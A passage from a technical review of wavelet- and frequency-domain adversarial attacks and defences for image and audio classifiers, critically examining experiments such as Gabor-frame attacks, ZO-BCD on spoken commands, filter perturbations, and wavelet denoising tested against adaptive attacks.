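| F-PGD, doubled limit | 42.7% | 39.7% | 77.6% | 58.5% |

The smaller limits are 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. For the Gabor attack, Kouni and colleagues chose an ellipsoid with the same volume as the baselines' set of allowed perturbations. They call this a fair comparison, but sets of equal volume can allow very different amounts of distortion.

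A two-dimensional example shows the problem. The ellipse $4a^2+b^2/4\le1$ has half-widths of 0.5 and 2, so its area equals that of a circle with radius 1. If the loss rises equally fast in both directions, with gradient (1, 1), the best perturbation in the circle raises it by 1.41. The best one in the ellipse, about (0.12, 1.94), raises it by 2.06 but has almost twice the $L_2$ size, so the increase per unit of $L_2$ is smaller. In any number of dimensions, if a linear loss has a gradient spread evenly over the axes, every stretched ellipsoid allows a larger increase in loss than a ball of equal volume.

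An attack can also be at a disadvantage when its allowed region has the same volume as the baselines'. In high dimensions, a ball with the same volume as the baselines' cube has a radius only about 48% of the distance from the cube's center to its corners. The Gabor perturbations could therefore have been larger or smaller than the baselines', depending on how stretched the ellipsoid is, and the paper reports no $L_2$ distances.

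The published settings suggest that the set of allowed perturbations is extremely stretched. Under them, the frame has only two frequencies in each direction, one with no oscillation and one that changes sign at every pixel, and its window is as wide as the image. Stripes that repeat every four pixels almost cancel out against all of these waves, so they barely count towards the limit. If the code follows these settings, the attacker can add such stripes almost freely, restricted mainly by the attack's 20 steps and the valid pixel range. Such wide windows also provide little of the spatial localisation that Kouni and colleagues use to explain the attack's success.

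The success rates fit this interpretation. Doubling the limit raised AutoAttack's transfer rate on ImageNet by more than 10 percentage points but changed the Gabor attack's rate by less than one. Something other than the nominal limit probably restricted the Gabor perturbations.

The baselines are also weak for measuring transfer. AutoAttack is designed to find errors on the network it attacks, not errors that transfer. Kouni and colleagues cite the transfer attack of Zheng and colleagues but do not compare theirs with it. Their definition of success also doesn't exclude images that the target misclassified before the attack. This can inflate the success rates on defended networks, which often misclassify more clean images.

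Kouni and colleagues argue that Gabor frames lead to norms closer to human perception, but their study had no human participants. They report SSIM only for example images, which they made with the doubled limits. The Gabor attack has the highest SSIM in these examples, though only "mildly" so on ordinary networks, and they judge that all three attacks keep reasonable visual quality. The attack doesn't optimise SSIM, so these values are better evidence than SSAH's low-frequency score. They also make it less likely that the perturbations were very large, at least in the images shown. But SSIM tolerates changes in textured regions, and a few examples aren't enough to establish the average quality of the images used to calculate the success rates.

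Kouni and colleagues conclude that working in the frequency domain is not enough, and that success depends on how the limit organises the perturbation. They call their analysis a "convincing partial answer" to why frequency-based attacks work. The algebra shows that the transform affects the attack through the shape of the limit, but the experiments don't show that the Gabor shape is particularly good. Testing that would require comparisons with ordinary $L_2$ PGD and with an equally stretched ellipsoid whose axes point in random directions, all at the same measured $L_2$ distortion.

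## Attacks on audio classifiers in the continuous wavelet domain

Cai and colleagues used ZO-BCD, their block-by-block sparse gradient attack, against one speech classifier in two domains, changing wavelet coefficients in some runs and the audio samples themselves in another. This comparison provides a control missing from their image experiments, where they never ran ZO-BCD on pixels and so couldn't isolate the effect of wavelets. The wavelet perturbations of the audio had much lower peaks, but the runs also used different step sizes.

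### ZO-BCD on spoken commands

The recordings come from SpeechCommands, a public collection of one-second clips that each contain one spoken word, such as "yes" or "left". The target was commandNet, a pretrained five-layer convolutional network that correctly labels 94.46% of unaltered test clips. Before the network receives a clip, a preprocessing step cuts it into short frames and measures the energy of each frame in a set of frequency bands. The bands follow the Bark scale, which imitates the frequency resolution of human hearing, with narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies. The network classifies the resulting grid of energies over time and frequency much like an image.

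Cai and colleagues searched for perturbations using Morse wavelets, a family of analytic wavelets, at 111 frequencies. This transform turns a clip's 16,000 samples into 1,776,000 coefficients, which they divided into about 6,020 random blocks of 295. Each step of the search used 52 queries and changed at most nine coefficients. The control, which searched over the samples instead, used the same block size and so had only about 54 blocks.

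| Attack | Step size | Success | Mean level | Peak, relative to the clip's | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, samples | 0.01 | 100% | +1.56 dB | 1.20 | 894 |
| Untargeted, wavelets | 0.02 | 99.9% | −13.89 dB | 0.20 | 3,452 |
| Untargeted, wavelets | 0.05 | 100% | −7.12 dB | 0.44 | 2,502 |
| Targeted, wavelets | 0.05 | 97.9% | −6.32 dB | 0.48 | 7,073 |

Each peak ratio is calculated as $10^{L/20}$, where $L$ is the level in dB. Because the levels are averages of decibel values over the clips, the ratios are geometric means.

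A positive level means that the perturbation is louder than the clip, despite the swapped terms in the paper's formula.

These attacks cause less distortion, but the distortion is still audible. In the quietest of the four, the perturbation's peak is a fifth of the clip's, and in the targeted attack it is nearly half. Cai and colleagues describe the result as a slight hiss and say a listener can easily make out the original word. Keeping the word recognizable is a much weaker requirement than keeping the hiss unnoticed. They did not run a formal listening test.

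### Step size

Cai and colleagues conclude that attacking in a wavelet domain is "much more effective" than attacking the samples. The wavelet attack's perturbation was 15.5 dB quieter, but the attack on the samples needed only about a quarter as many queries. As with SimBA on images, an attacker can usually trade a quieter perturbation for fewer queries, or the reverse, by changing the step size.

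In the two untargeted wavelet runs, raising the step size from 0.02 to 0.05 raised the level by 6.8 dB and cut the queries by 28%. Step size alone had an effect almost half as large as the gap between the domains. The step sizes in the two domains also have different units, so changing a sample by 0.01 alters the sound by a different amount than changing a wavelet coefficient by 0.01. Cai and colleagues lowered the step size to 0.01 for the samples because the search was otherwise unstable, and they report no smaller value.

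If the attack on the samples responded to step size as the wavelet attack did, a step size of about 0.0012 would lower its level to −13.9 dB and raise the number of queries to roughly 1,900, still well below 3,452. This is a long extrapolation from two runs in a different domain, so it is too unreliable to do more than justify running the experiment.

### Peak level and energy

The loudness measure also favours the wavelet attack, because it depends only on the largest change to any sample. By the peak-spreading rule, spreading the energy of one sample evenly over about 35 samples lowers the measured loudness by 15.5 dB. Those 35 samples last about two milliseconds, or a little over two cycles of a 1,000-hertz wave. Spreading could therefore account for the whole gap, even if the wavelet attack used no less energy.

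The query counts give a rough idea of the energy. At 52 queries per step, 894 queries allow about 17 steps, which change at most 155 of the 16,000 samples. Even if each change were as large as the reported peak, the perturbation's root-mean-square (RMS) over the whole second would be only 0.12 times the clip's peak. The wavelet perturbation sounds like a hiss. If it resembles Gaussian noise, whose peak over 16,000 samples is about four times its RMS, its peak of 0.20 corresponds to an RMS of about 0.05. The perturbation of the samples would have less energy than the wavelet perturbation if its changes were typically below 40% of the largest one.

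These estimates can't show which perturbation has more energy. Reporting $L_2$ distortion alongside the peak would have shown this. The estimates also assume that the search stopped at the first success, and whether it did is as unclear here as in the image experiment.

The targeted attack shows the same weakness of the peak measure. It used the same step size as the louder untargeted wavelet attack and 2.8 times as many queries, yet its peak was only 0.8 dB higher. The additional waves probably fall at different times and frequencies, so they rarely add up on the same sample. If each step added equal energy, the total energy would be about 4.5 dB higher.

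### Why short waves may suit this classifier

There is a better argument for wavelets, which starts from how the classifier processes sound. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, give the usual formula for a spectrogram, the grid of energies by time and frequency. Let $a[n]$ be the samples and $w$ a smooth window that selects one frame. The energy at time $m$ and frequency $\omega$ is

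$$P(m,\omega)=|A(m,\omega)|^2,\qquad A(m,\omega)=\sum_n a[n]\,w[n-m]\,e^{-j\omega n}.$$

A Bark spectrum adds up these energies within each band. If $\phi$ is the phase of $A(m,\omega)$, differentiating with respect to one sample gives

$$\frac{\partial P(m,\omega)}{\partial a[n]}=2\,w[n-m]\,|A(m,\omega)|\cos(\omega n+\phi).$$

As a function of $n$, the right-hand side is a short wave, a cosine of frequency $\omega$ that fades in and out with the window. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the spectrogram is a weighted sum of such waves, one for each cell of the grid. If the loss depends mainly on a few cells, the gradient consists mainly of a few short waves.

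In an invented example, the gradient is a single wave of constant amplitude that lasts 400 samples (25 milliseconds). One coefficient of a matching wave holds all of its energy, while the nine largest samples hold about 4.5%. To have the same effect on a linear classifier, an attacker who may change only those nine samples needs a peak about 22 times as high (27 dB more) as one who adds the whole wave. An isolated click spreads its energy over all frequencies, so most of it goes to cells that don't affect the decision.

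This argument is stronger than the one for images, because the waves come from the classifier's own preprocessing and not from the appearance of the input. It still doesn't guarantee a sparse gradient, since the loss may depend on many cells at once. The waves also match imperfectly, because all frames of a spectrogram usually have the same length, while wavelets get shorter as their frequency rises.

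Attackers may not have to search in a wavelet domain, because one who can change all 400 samples in the example can add the same wave without any transform. ZO-BCD's limit of nine changes per step puts the samples at a disadvantage. The experiment therefore compares sparse changes to waves with sparse changes to samples, and a black-box attack that changes all samples at once would be a useful third case. Alzantot and colleagues had already used a genetic algorithm to attack SpeechCommands without gradients in 2018. But according to Cai and colleagues, Alzantot's team did not report the loudness of its perturbations, and its number of queries is unclear.

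### Quieter attacks that use gradients

Attackers with access to a model's gradients have found much quieter perturbations by changing the audio samples directly. The attack in Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* makes DeepSpeech, a speech transcription network, output any phrase the attacker chooses. It succeeded every time, with a mean level of −31 dB, which is a peak ratio of 0.028. The level rose to −20 dB when the original recording was classical music, and to −18 dB when the attacker used 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output. An improved loss lowered the mean for ordinary speech to −38 dB, but the resulting audio reliably fooled DeepSpeech only when it used a simpler decoding method.

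Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, focused more on speed. They trained a network to turn a clip and a target label into a perturbation in a single pass. During training, they clipped the perturbation to a limit that shrank over time and penalised its $L_2$ norm to keep it small. They report a speedup of up to 214 times over earlier attacks that optimise each perturbation separately.

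A universal perturbation is a single sound that the attacker can add to many different recordings. Vadillo and Santana constructed one in 2019 that makes a SpeechCommands classifier mislabel clips of a given word. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) does the same for transcription. Its perturbation succeeded on 89% of recordings at about −32 dB and on 56% at about −42 dB.

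The table puts these beside the wavelet attack. The levels for the two other keyword attacks come from Cai and colleagues' summary.

| Attack | Aim | Success | Mean level | Peak ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | A chosen keyword | 97.9% | −6.3 dB | 0.48 |
| Xie and colleagues | A chosen keyword, in one pass | 93.6% or 97.8% | about −30 dB | 0.03 |
| Vadillo and Santana | Any wrong keyword, universal | 70.3% or 70.4% | −41.6 dB | 0.008 |
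| Carlini and Wagner | A chosen phrase | 100% | −31 dB | 0.028 |

Two of the success rates are uncertain because Cai and colleagues give different numbers in their main results and their appendix. The wavelet attack leads the generator of Xie and colleagues by 0.1 percentage points if the higher figure is right and by 4.3 if the lower one is. For Alzantot and colleagues, the main table gives 89.0% and the appendix gives 87%. The appendix also gives 89% as the share of successfully attacked clips that volunteers still labelled correctly, so the main table may show that number by mistake.

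Cai and colleagues emphasise that their attack succeeds more often than even white-box attacks. But its peak is about 15 times the generator's, which makes success easier. They acknowledge that success rate isn't the only criterion, and their attack works with far less information, since it has no access to gradients. The result is reasonable for a black-box attack, though poor for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

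### Psychoacoustic masking

An attacker can also make a perturbation harder to hear without lowering its peak. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies while it lasts and for a short time afterwards. This effect, called psychoacoustic masking, is the audio counterpart of texture masking in images. MP3 encoders use it to set how coarsely they round each part of a recording.

Masking lets the attacker set a separate limit for each time and frequency. For each frame $m$ and frequency $k$, the attacker estimates from the original clip a threshold $\theta_x(m,k)$, the level below which the clip hides an added sound. A penalty on the audible part of the perturbation is then

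$$\sum_{m,k}\max\big(0,\;D_\delta(m,k)-\theta_x(m,k)\big),$$

where $D_\delta(m,k)$ is the perturbation's level in that frame and at that frequency. The penalty allows a fairly strong perturbation under a loud vowel but discourages a faint hiss in the silence before the word. The peak measure would rank these the other way round. Computing the penalty doesn't require any queries, so a black-box attacker could use it too.

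ZO-BCD doesn't account for masking. It penalises the number of changed coefficients, whether they fall during a vowel or a pause. Wavelet coefficients and spectrogram cells each have a time and a frequency, so either would be convenient for masking. An attacker can calculate a masking penalty on a spectrogram while still searching over the samples.

Hiding a perturbation through masking may also conflict with fooling the classifier. Many audio classifiers take the logarithm of the energies before processing them. The sensitivity of $\log P$ to a sample is proportional to $1/|A|$, so it is greatest where the clip is quiet. Suppose speech has an amplitude of 1 in one band and 0.01 in another, and the attacker adds a wave of amplitude 0.1 to each. The loud band rises by at most 0.8 dB and the quiet band by about 20 dB. The first change is much easier to hide, but the second changes the classifier's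 input far more. How much masking can reduce an attack's audibility therefore depends on whether the classifier relies on the loud parts of the sound.

### Classifiers that take wavelet spectrograms as input

Some classifiers use wavelets in their own preprocessing, which is separate from the choice of domain in which an attack searches for perturbations. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) trained separate copies of the image network ResNet-18 on spectrograms made with the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC, a condensed version of the STFT) and wavelets. They call the wavelet method a "discrete wavelet transform", but mostly used the complex Morlet wavelet, which belongs to the continuous transform. The sounds were dog barks, sirens, drills and similar noises from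 three datasets.

They then ran six white-box attacks directly on the spectrograms. All three kinds of classifier were easy to fool. The fooling scores, measured as an area under a curve with a maximum of 1, were between 0.90 and 0.95 for wavelets and reached 0.99 for the other two. The clearer difference was in the computation required. These are the average numbers of gradient computations for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with ranges over different spectrogram settings:

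| Dataset | MFCC | STFT | Wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10 | 1,149–1,471 | 1,415–2,008 | 4,205–4,439 |
| ESC-50 | 2,318–2,744 | 1,995–2,412 | 3,981–4,575 |
| UrbanSound8K | 2,791–3,805 | 2,569–3,342 | 4,684–4,879 |

Esmaeilpour and colleagues treat the need for more gradient computations as protection. This protection is weak because a white-box attacker can usually compute a few thousand more gradients. The number needed also depends on the attack's settings, and it doesn't measure how large or audible the successful perturbations were.

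Wavelet spectrograms did worse on transferability. Averaged over the three datasets and all pairs of three networks, 69% of perturbations transferred with wavelets, 62% with the STFT and 58% with MFCC. An attacker without access to the target would therefore have succeeded most often against the wavelet classifiers.

Wavelets showed no consistent advantage in a related experiment either. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) trained six networks on both clean and attacked spectrograms, then attacked them again under a limit on $L_2$ distortion. The average fooling scores for wavelet and STFT spectrograms differed by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

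All of these attacks change the spectrogram, not the sound. Making a spectrogram loses information, as the 2020 version of the study says, although the 2022 paper describes the two as convertible into each other without loss. The energies don't include phase, and neighbouring frames overlap, so an arbitrarily changed spectrogram may not match any recording. If the attacker reconstructs a sound that comes close, the classifier's preprocessing may not reproduce the full perturbation. ZO-BCD avoids this problem by inverting the transform before each query and testing the actual sound.

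Esmaeilpour and colleagues also attacked some networks that take raw audio. The attacks reduced performance by 30% on average, but multiplying the changed audio by a small random factor restored the correct label. Perturbations that barely cross the decision boundary often fail under such small changes. Cai and colleagues do not report whether their audio perturbations still work after a change in volume.

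### Filter perturbations and newer models

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues made some frequency bands louder and others quieter throughout the recording, as a different microphone or room might, rather than adding a few short waves. They attacked two pretrained networks, the transformer PaSST and the convolutional network CNN14, after fine-tuning them on SpeechCommands, environmental sounds and musical instruments.

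The attack multiplies each band of the spectrogram by its own factor $h_i$, which starts at 1 and must stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. It has only 128 factors to choose for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, compared with 1,776,000 coefficients in the wavelet attack. At each step, it updates the factors by

$$h_i\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(h_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_j\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big),$$

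where $x_{ij}$ is the spectrogram value in band $i$ and frame $j$, $\ell$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size.

Both networks were highly vulnerable, even for small $\varepsilon$. The attack found errors significantly more often than a random search over the same filters in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. The exception was CNN14 on musical instruments.

The attack may be weaker than it could be because the printed formula for the gradient of $h_i$ leaves out weights. Changing $h_i$ changes each $x_{ij}$ in proportion to its original value, so each term of the sum should be weighted by that value. Suppose a band has the original values 10 and 1 in two frames, with loss gradients of 1 and −2. The printed sum is −1, so the attack lowers $h_i$, but the weighted sum is 8, so raising $h_i$ would have increased the loss. If the code follows the printed formula, correcting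 it might cause more misclassifications. The error would also help explain why, at $\varepsilon=1$, the attack often failed to find the most destructive filter, which sets every band to zero.

Peak level is also a poor measure of audibility for filters. A filter that multiplies every band's amplitude by 1.5 creates a perturbation with half the clip's amplitude, or −6 dB. This is almost the same level as in Cai and colleagues' targeted attack, but the result is the original recording played 3.5 dB louder, with no added hiss. Dettmer and colleagues say that their examples sound more natural than conventional ones, which is plausible because a filter preserves the rhythm of the sound. They provide recordings but did not run a listening study, which they suggest for future work.

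The results show that architectures more recent than commandNet are still easy to fool. They don't show whether wavelets would help an attacker against them, because Dettmer and colleagues tested only filters. A black-box version would be an interesting rival to ZO-BCD, because it could estimate the full gradient for PaSST with about 128 queries per step, one for each factor, without assuming that the gradient is sparse.

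## Wavelet denoising and other defences

Defenders can also use wavelets to clean an image before classifying it. Photographs have a few large wavelet coefficients and many small ones, whereas random noise spreads over all of them, so setting the small coefficients to zero removes much of the noise and little of the picture. Whether this stops an adversarial perturbation depends on which coefficients the attacker changed and whether the attacker knew about the denoising.

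### Thresholding

*WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the defender transforms the image, filters the detail coefficients and inverts the transform. The simplest filter, hard thresholding, sets every coefficient smaller than a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Take the step signal (4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9) again, whose only non-zero Haar coefficients are 18.38 and −7.07, and a threshold of 0.5. Here is what happens to three small changes:

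| Change to the samples | Effect on the coefficients | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 and −0.2 in turn, on all eight | Four zeros become 0.28 | Gone |
| +0.28, +0.28, −0.28, −0.28 on the first four | One zero becomes 0.57 | Still there |
| +0.1 on the first four, −0.1 on the last four | −7.07 becomes −6.79 | Still there |

The first two changes have the same $L_2$ size, but only the second survives the threshold, because all its energy is in one coefficient. The third is half as large but also survives, because it alters a coefficient that was already large. The threshold applies to the sum of image and perturbation, so an attacker can hide small changes in the coefficients of a strong edge.

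The filter also does not distinguish perturbations from faint texture. If the ripple in the first row had been part of the original signal, thresholding would still have removed it.

Li and colleagues use soft thresholding, which also moves the surviving coefficients towards zero by the threshold $\lambda$:

$$S(c)=\mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\lambda,\,0).$$

In the example, this shrinks the second change from 0.57 to 0.07. But it also shrinks the edge coefficient from −7.07 to −6.57, which lowers the jump from 5 to 4.65, and it does nothing about the third change.

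Even against random noise, the benefit for a classifier can be small. Li and colleagues applied a one-level transform with $\lambda=0.1$ to noisy ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's error score fell from 81.31 to 79.45, on a scale where the older network AlexNet has 100.

### ZO-BCD's images after thresholding

Cai and colleagues tested hard thresholding on images that their query-based attack, ZO-BCD, had already made Inception-v3 misclassify. They tried the Haar transform, the db45 wavelet that the attack itself uses, and the cosine transform. These are the percentages of images that got their correct label back at each threshold:

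| Attack | Filter | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coefficients | Haar | 74 | 75 | 76 | 75 |
| All coefficients | db45 | 74 | 72 | 71 | 63 |
| All coefficients | Cosine | 72 | 79 | 75 | 67 |
| Large coefficients only | Haar | 75 | 72 | 78 | 76 |
| Large coefficients only | db45 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 63 |
| Large coefficients only | Cosine | 62 | 74 | 68 | 58 |

The best filter against the full attack, the cosine transform at a threshold of 0.10, restored 79% of labels. Since the attack had succeeded on 92% of images, about 19% would still be misclassified, assuming the filter did no harm to the others. Cai and colleagues don't report whether it did, and they tested no clean images. The effect of the lost detail on clean-image accuracy is therefore unknown, though the falling numbers for db45 and the cosine transform at higher thresholds suggest it can be substantial.

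They conclude that a mismatched transform defends best. A plausible reason is that it spreads each of the attack's changes over many coefficients, leaving them small enough for a threshold to remove. Judging by the query count, the full attack takes about 41 steps and changes at most 410 coefficients. To produce an $L_2$ distortion of 14.1, those coefficients must change by about 0.7 each (as a root mean square). If the search ran to its limit of 10,000 queries, the root-mean-square change would still be 0.32. Most of these changes are probably too large for a db45 threshold of 0.20 to remove. In a different basis, a change of 0.7 spread evenly over 100 coefficients is only 0.07 in each, and a threshold of 0.10 removes it wherever the image's own coefficients are small.

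The results only partly fit this explanation. Haar did at least as well as db45 in all eight comparisons, but the cosine transform beat db45 in only four. Haar may instead do better because it distorts the image less. Removing a coefficient of the 90-weight db45 filter leaves ripples across a large part of the image. Attacking the Haar coefficients and then defending with each wavelet in turn would distinguish between the two explanations.

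Denoising with db45 also worked surprisingly well. The large-coefficient attack changes only coefficients above 0.05, so a db45 threshold of 0.05 should leave most of the perturbation in place, yet it restored 71% of labels. The filter may remove some of the perturbation because the symmetric borders make the transform redundant, so one changed coefficient can become several smaller ones when the defender transforms the image again. The filter also removes faint detail from the image itself. If the attacked images lie very close to the decision boundary, almost any small change can push them back, much as a random change in volume restored the labels of some attacked recordings. Adding random noise of the same size as the filter's change would have tested this second explanation.

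### Attacking the filter and the classifier together

Cai and colleagues finished each attack before applying the filter, so the attacker could not adapt to it. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and attacks the filter and classifier as one system. If $T$ is the filter, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ that makes $C(T(x+\delta))$ wrong, instead of $C(x+\delta)$.

For a query-based attack this requires almost no extra work, because every query goes through the filter. ZO-BCD's probes of ±0.01 would have no effect on coefficients that the filter sets to zero, but the attacker can skip those and search the large ones. Cai and colleagues came close to running this test when they attacked images whose small db45 coefficients they had already set to zero, and succeeded on 96% of them. Filtering those images again at the same threshold, 0.05, should change them little, apart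 from border effects. The filter would probably give very little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

An attacker who uses gradients has to differentiate through the filter. This is easy for hard thresholding, since the derivative is 1 for each coefficient the filter keeps and 0 for each one it removes. Filters that round values are harder. Suppose a filter rounds pixels to the nearest 0.1, so that 0.52 becomes 0.5. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. A gradient attack then makes no progress, and the defence looks robust even though the classifier is as vulnerable as before.

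Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a way round this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real filter to compute the loss, but computes the gradient as if the filter returned its input unchanged. In the example, if the loss rises with the filtered pixel, BPDA keeps raising the pixel until it passes 0.55 and the filter's output jumps to 0.6. The approximation works because a filtered image has to resemble the original.

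They examined nine recently published defences and found that seven depended on hidden or misleading gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six cleaned its inputs with methods such as JPEG compression. Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, write that input transformations can cope with some black-box attacks but "shrivel under the white-box adversarial attacks". High accuracy on adversarial images made without knowledge of the filter is therefore weak evidence of security.

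### WaveTransform against defended networks

Anshumaan et al. tested their white-box subband attack, WaveTransform, against a defence by Wang and colleagues that smooths the early layers of the network. These are the percentages of images classified correctly:

| Network | No attack | LL | HH | All subbands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.38 | 3.11 | 13.77 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed | 91.92 | 2.42 | 10.05 | 0.11 |
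| Fashion-MNIST, undefended | 87.88 | 59.04 | 80.56 | 58.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST, smoothed | 81.29 | 57.99 | 74.84 | 57.84 |

Smoothing lowered the accuracy in every column. Anshumaan et al. suggest that smoothing raises the fooling rate, but on CIFAR-10 the difference for the full attack is only five images out of 10,000. On Fashion-MNIST the defence helped slightly among images that the network classified correctly before the attack. WaveTransform fooled 34% of these on the undefended network and 29% on the smoothed one. Accuracy still fell because smoothing lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.6 percentage points.

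They also report that smoothing raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD, the standard pixel attack, by 30%, and conclude that WaveTransform is more resilient than PGD. But they don't state whether each attack used the gradients of the smoothed network. If WaveTransform did and PGD did not, this alone could explain the gap.

Adversarial training is a stronger defence. It trains the network on adversarial examples, generating new ones as the network changes. Anshumaan et al. used WaveTransform to attack two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. The attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with Madry and colleagues' method from 87.03% to 60.81%, and that of a WideResNet trained with TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' method, from 84.92% to 62.73%.

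These drops are less impressive when compared with those from pixel attacks, which Anshumaan et al. did not run on the two networks. RobustBench lists a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet with exactly the same clean accuracies, and AutoAttack, at nearly the same pixel limit, lowers them to about 49% and 53%. Yan and colleagues had similar results with PGD, 20 steps of which lowered the accuracy of one of their adversarially trained networks from 87.25% on clean images to 54.45%.

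WaveTransform therefore seems clearly weaker than good pixel attacks on robust networks. Its large step size may be the reason, since a single step takes most of the changed pixels to their limit. That hardly matters on an undefended network, where almost any perturbation in roughly the right direction works, but attacking a robust network requires a more careful search.

### A learned denoiser

In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed threshold with a trained network. They observed that attacks disturb the detail subbands more than LL, but they reject deleting the details because the classifier needs them to stay accurate on clean inputs.

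The denoiser built by Pramanick and colleagues works at three scales. At the first, one transformer block extracts features from the attacked image, and another extracts features from the sum of its LH, HL and HH subbands, enlarged to the size of the image. A cross-attention step combines the two, using the image features to select relevant information from the detail features. The denoiser repeats this on the LL subband, and again on the LL subband of that subband, then merges the three results into a cleaned image. They train it to reproduce the clean original, then freeze it and retrain the classifier on denoised adversarial images.

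They tested the defence on small images with four gradient attacks. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-34 under PGD:

| Dataset | Pixel limit | Clean, undefended | PGD, denoiser only | PGD, denoiser and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.10% | 89.83% | 98.37% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 91.54% | 78.77% | 88.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 92.11% | 74.81% | 83.29% |

The CIFAR-10 result would be extraordinary if it held against an adaptive attacker. Yan and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept at most about 55% accuracy under PGD, even at a smaller perturbation limit of 0.031. But Pramanick and colleagues describe no attack that computes gradients through the denoiser. Accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method was 84.06%, less than a point higher than under PGD, compared with a seven-point gap for Yan and colleagues' main network. When PGD's many steps lower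 accuracy barely more than a single step does, the attacker is probably following the wrong gradient. An adaptive test would be easy to run because the denoiser is a differentiable network, so the attacker wouldn't need BPDA.

The paper also doesn't report how the denoiser affects accuracy on clean images. The figures for the denoiser without retraining may contain an error. On CIFAR-10 they are exactly 10.00 percentage points higher than those of the adversarial training baseline for all four attacks, which is very unlikely for independent measurements.

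### Wavelet layers inside the network

Other defences put the transform inside the classifier. Image networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps, usually by keeping the largest of four neighbouring values or skipping every second position. Li and colleagues' WaveCNets instead apply a wavelet transform, pass on the LL subband and discard the detail subbands, so that less noise reaches the later layers.

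For ResNet-101, the best wavelet raised accuracy on PGD images from 53.94% to 58.28% and clean accuracy by about one point. But Li and colleagues made the adversarial images on Inception-v3, so they measured only resistance to transferred perturbations, and they acknowledge that specially trained defences do better. The longer db6 filter slightly lowered accuracy on PGD images. The Haar version gained 3.4 points, but the Haar LL value is just twice the average of the four inputs, so ordinary average pooling would do the same apart from the scale.

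Yan and colleagues combine a wavelet layer with adversarial training. Near the end of the network, their layer adds the four subbands and divides by four. With Haar filters, this has a surprisingly simple result. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the values in a 2 × 2 block, from top left to bottom right. Then

$$\tfrac14(\mathrm{LL}+\mathrm{LH}+\mathrm{HL}+\mathrm{HH})=\tfrac14\cdot 2a=\tfrac{a}{2},$$

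because $b$, $c$ and $d$ cancel. (With the opposite sign convention for the differences, $d$ remains instead of $a$.) The layer keeps one value in four, halves it and throws the rest away, so it doesn't balance low and high frequencies as Yan and colleagues intend.

The layer's measured effect is correspondingly small. Adding it to an adversarially trained WideResNet raised accuracy by 0.08 points under PGD and by at most 0.6 points under the other attacks. On a smaller ResNet, the changes ranged from −0.76 to +0.48 points. Repeated training runs of the same method differed by similar amounts, so nearly all of the network's robustness comes from adversarial training.

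Yan and colleagues tested their network with BPDA and report an accuracy of 47.19% at a pixel limit of 0.155. However, the network has no rounding filter for BPDA to get around, and a stronger version of PGD had already lowered its accuracy to 51.77% at a limit of 0.031. A limit five times as large should have lowered accuracy much further, so the BPDA attack probably missed most of the perturbations that would have fooled the network.
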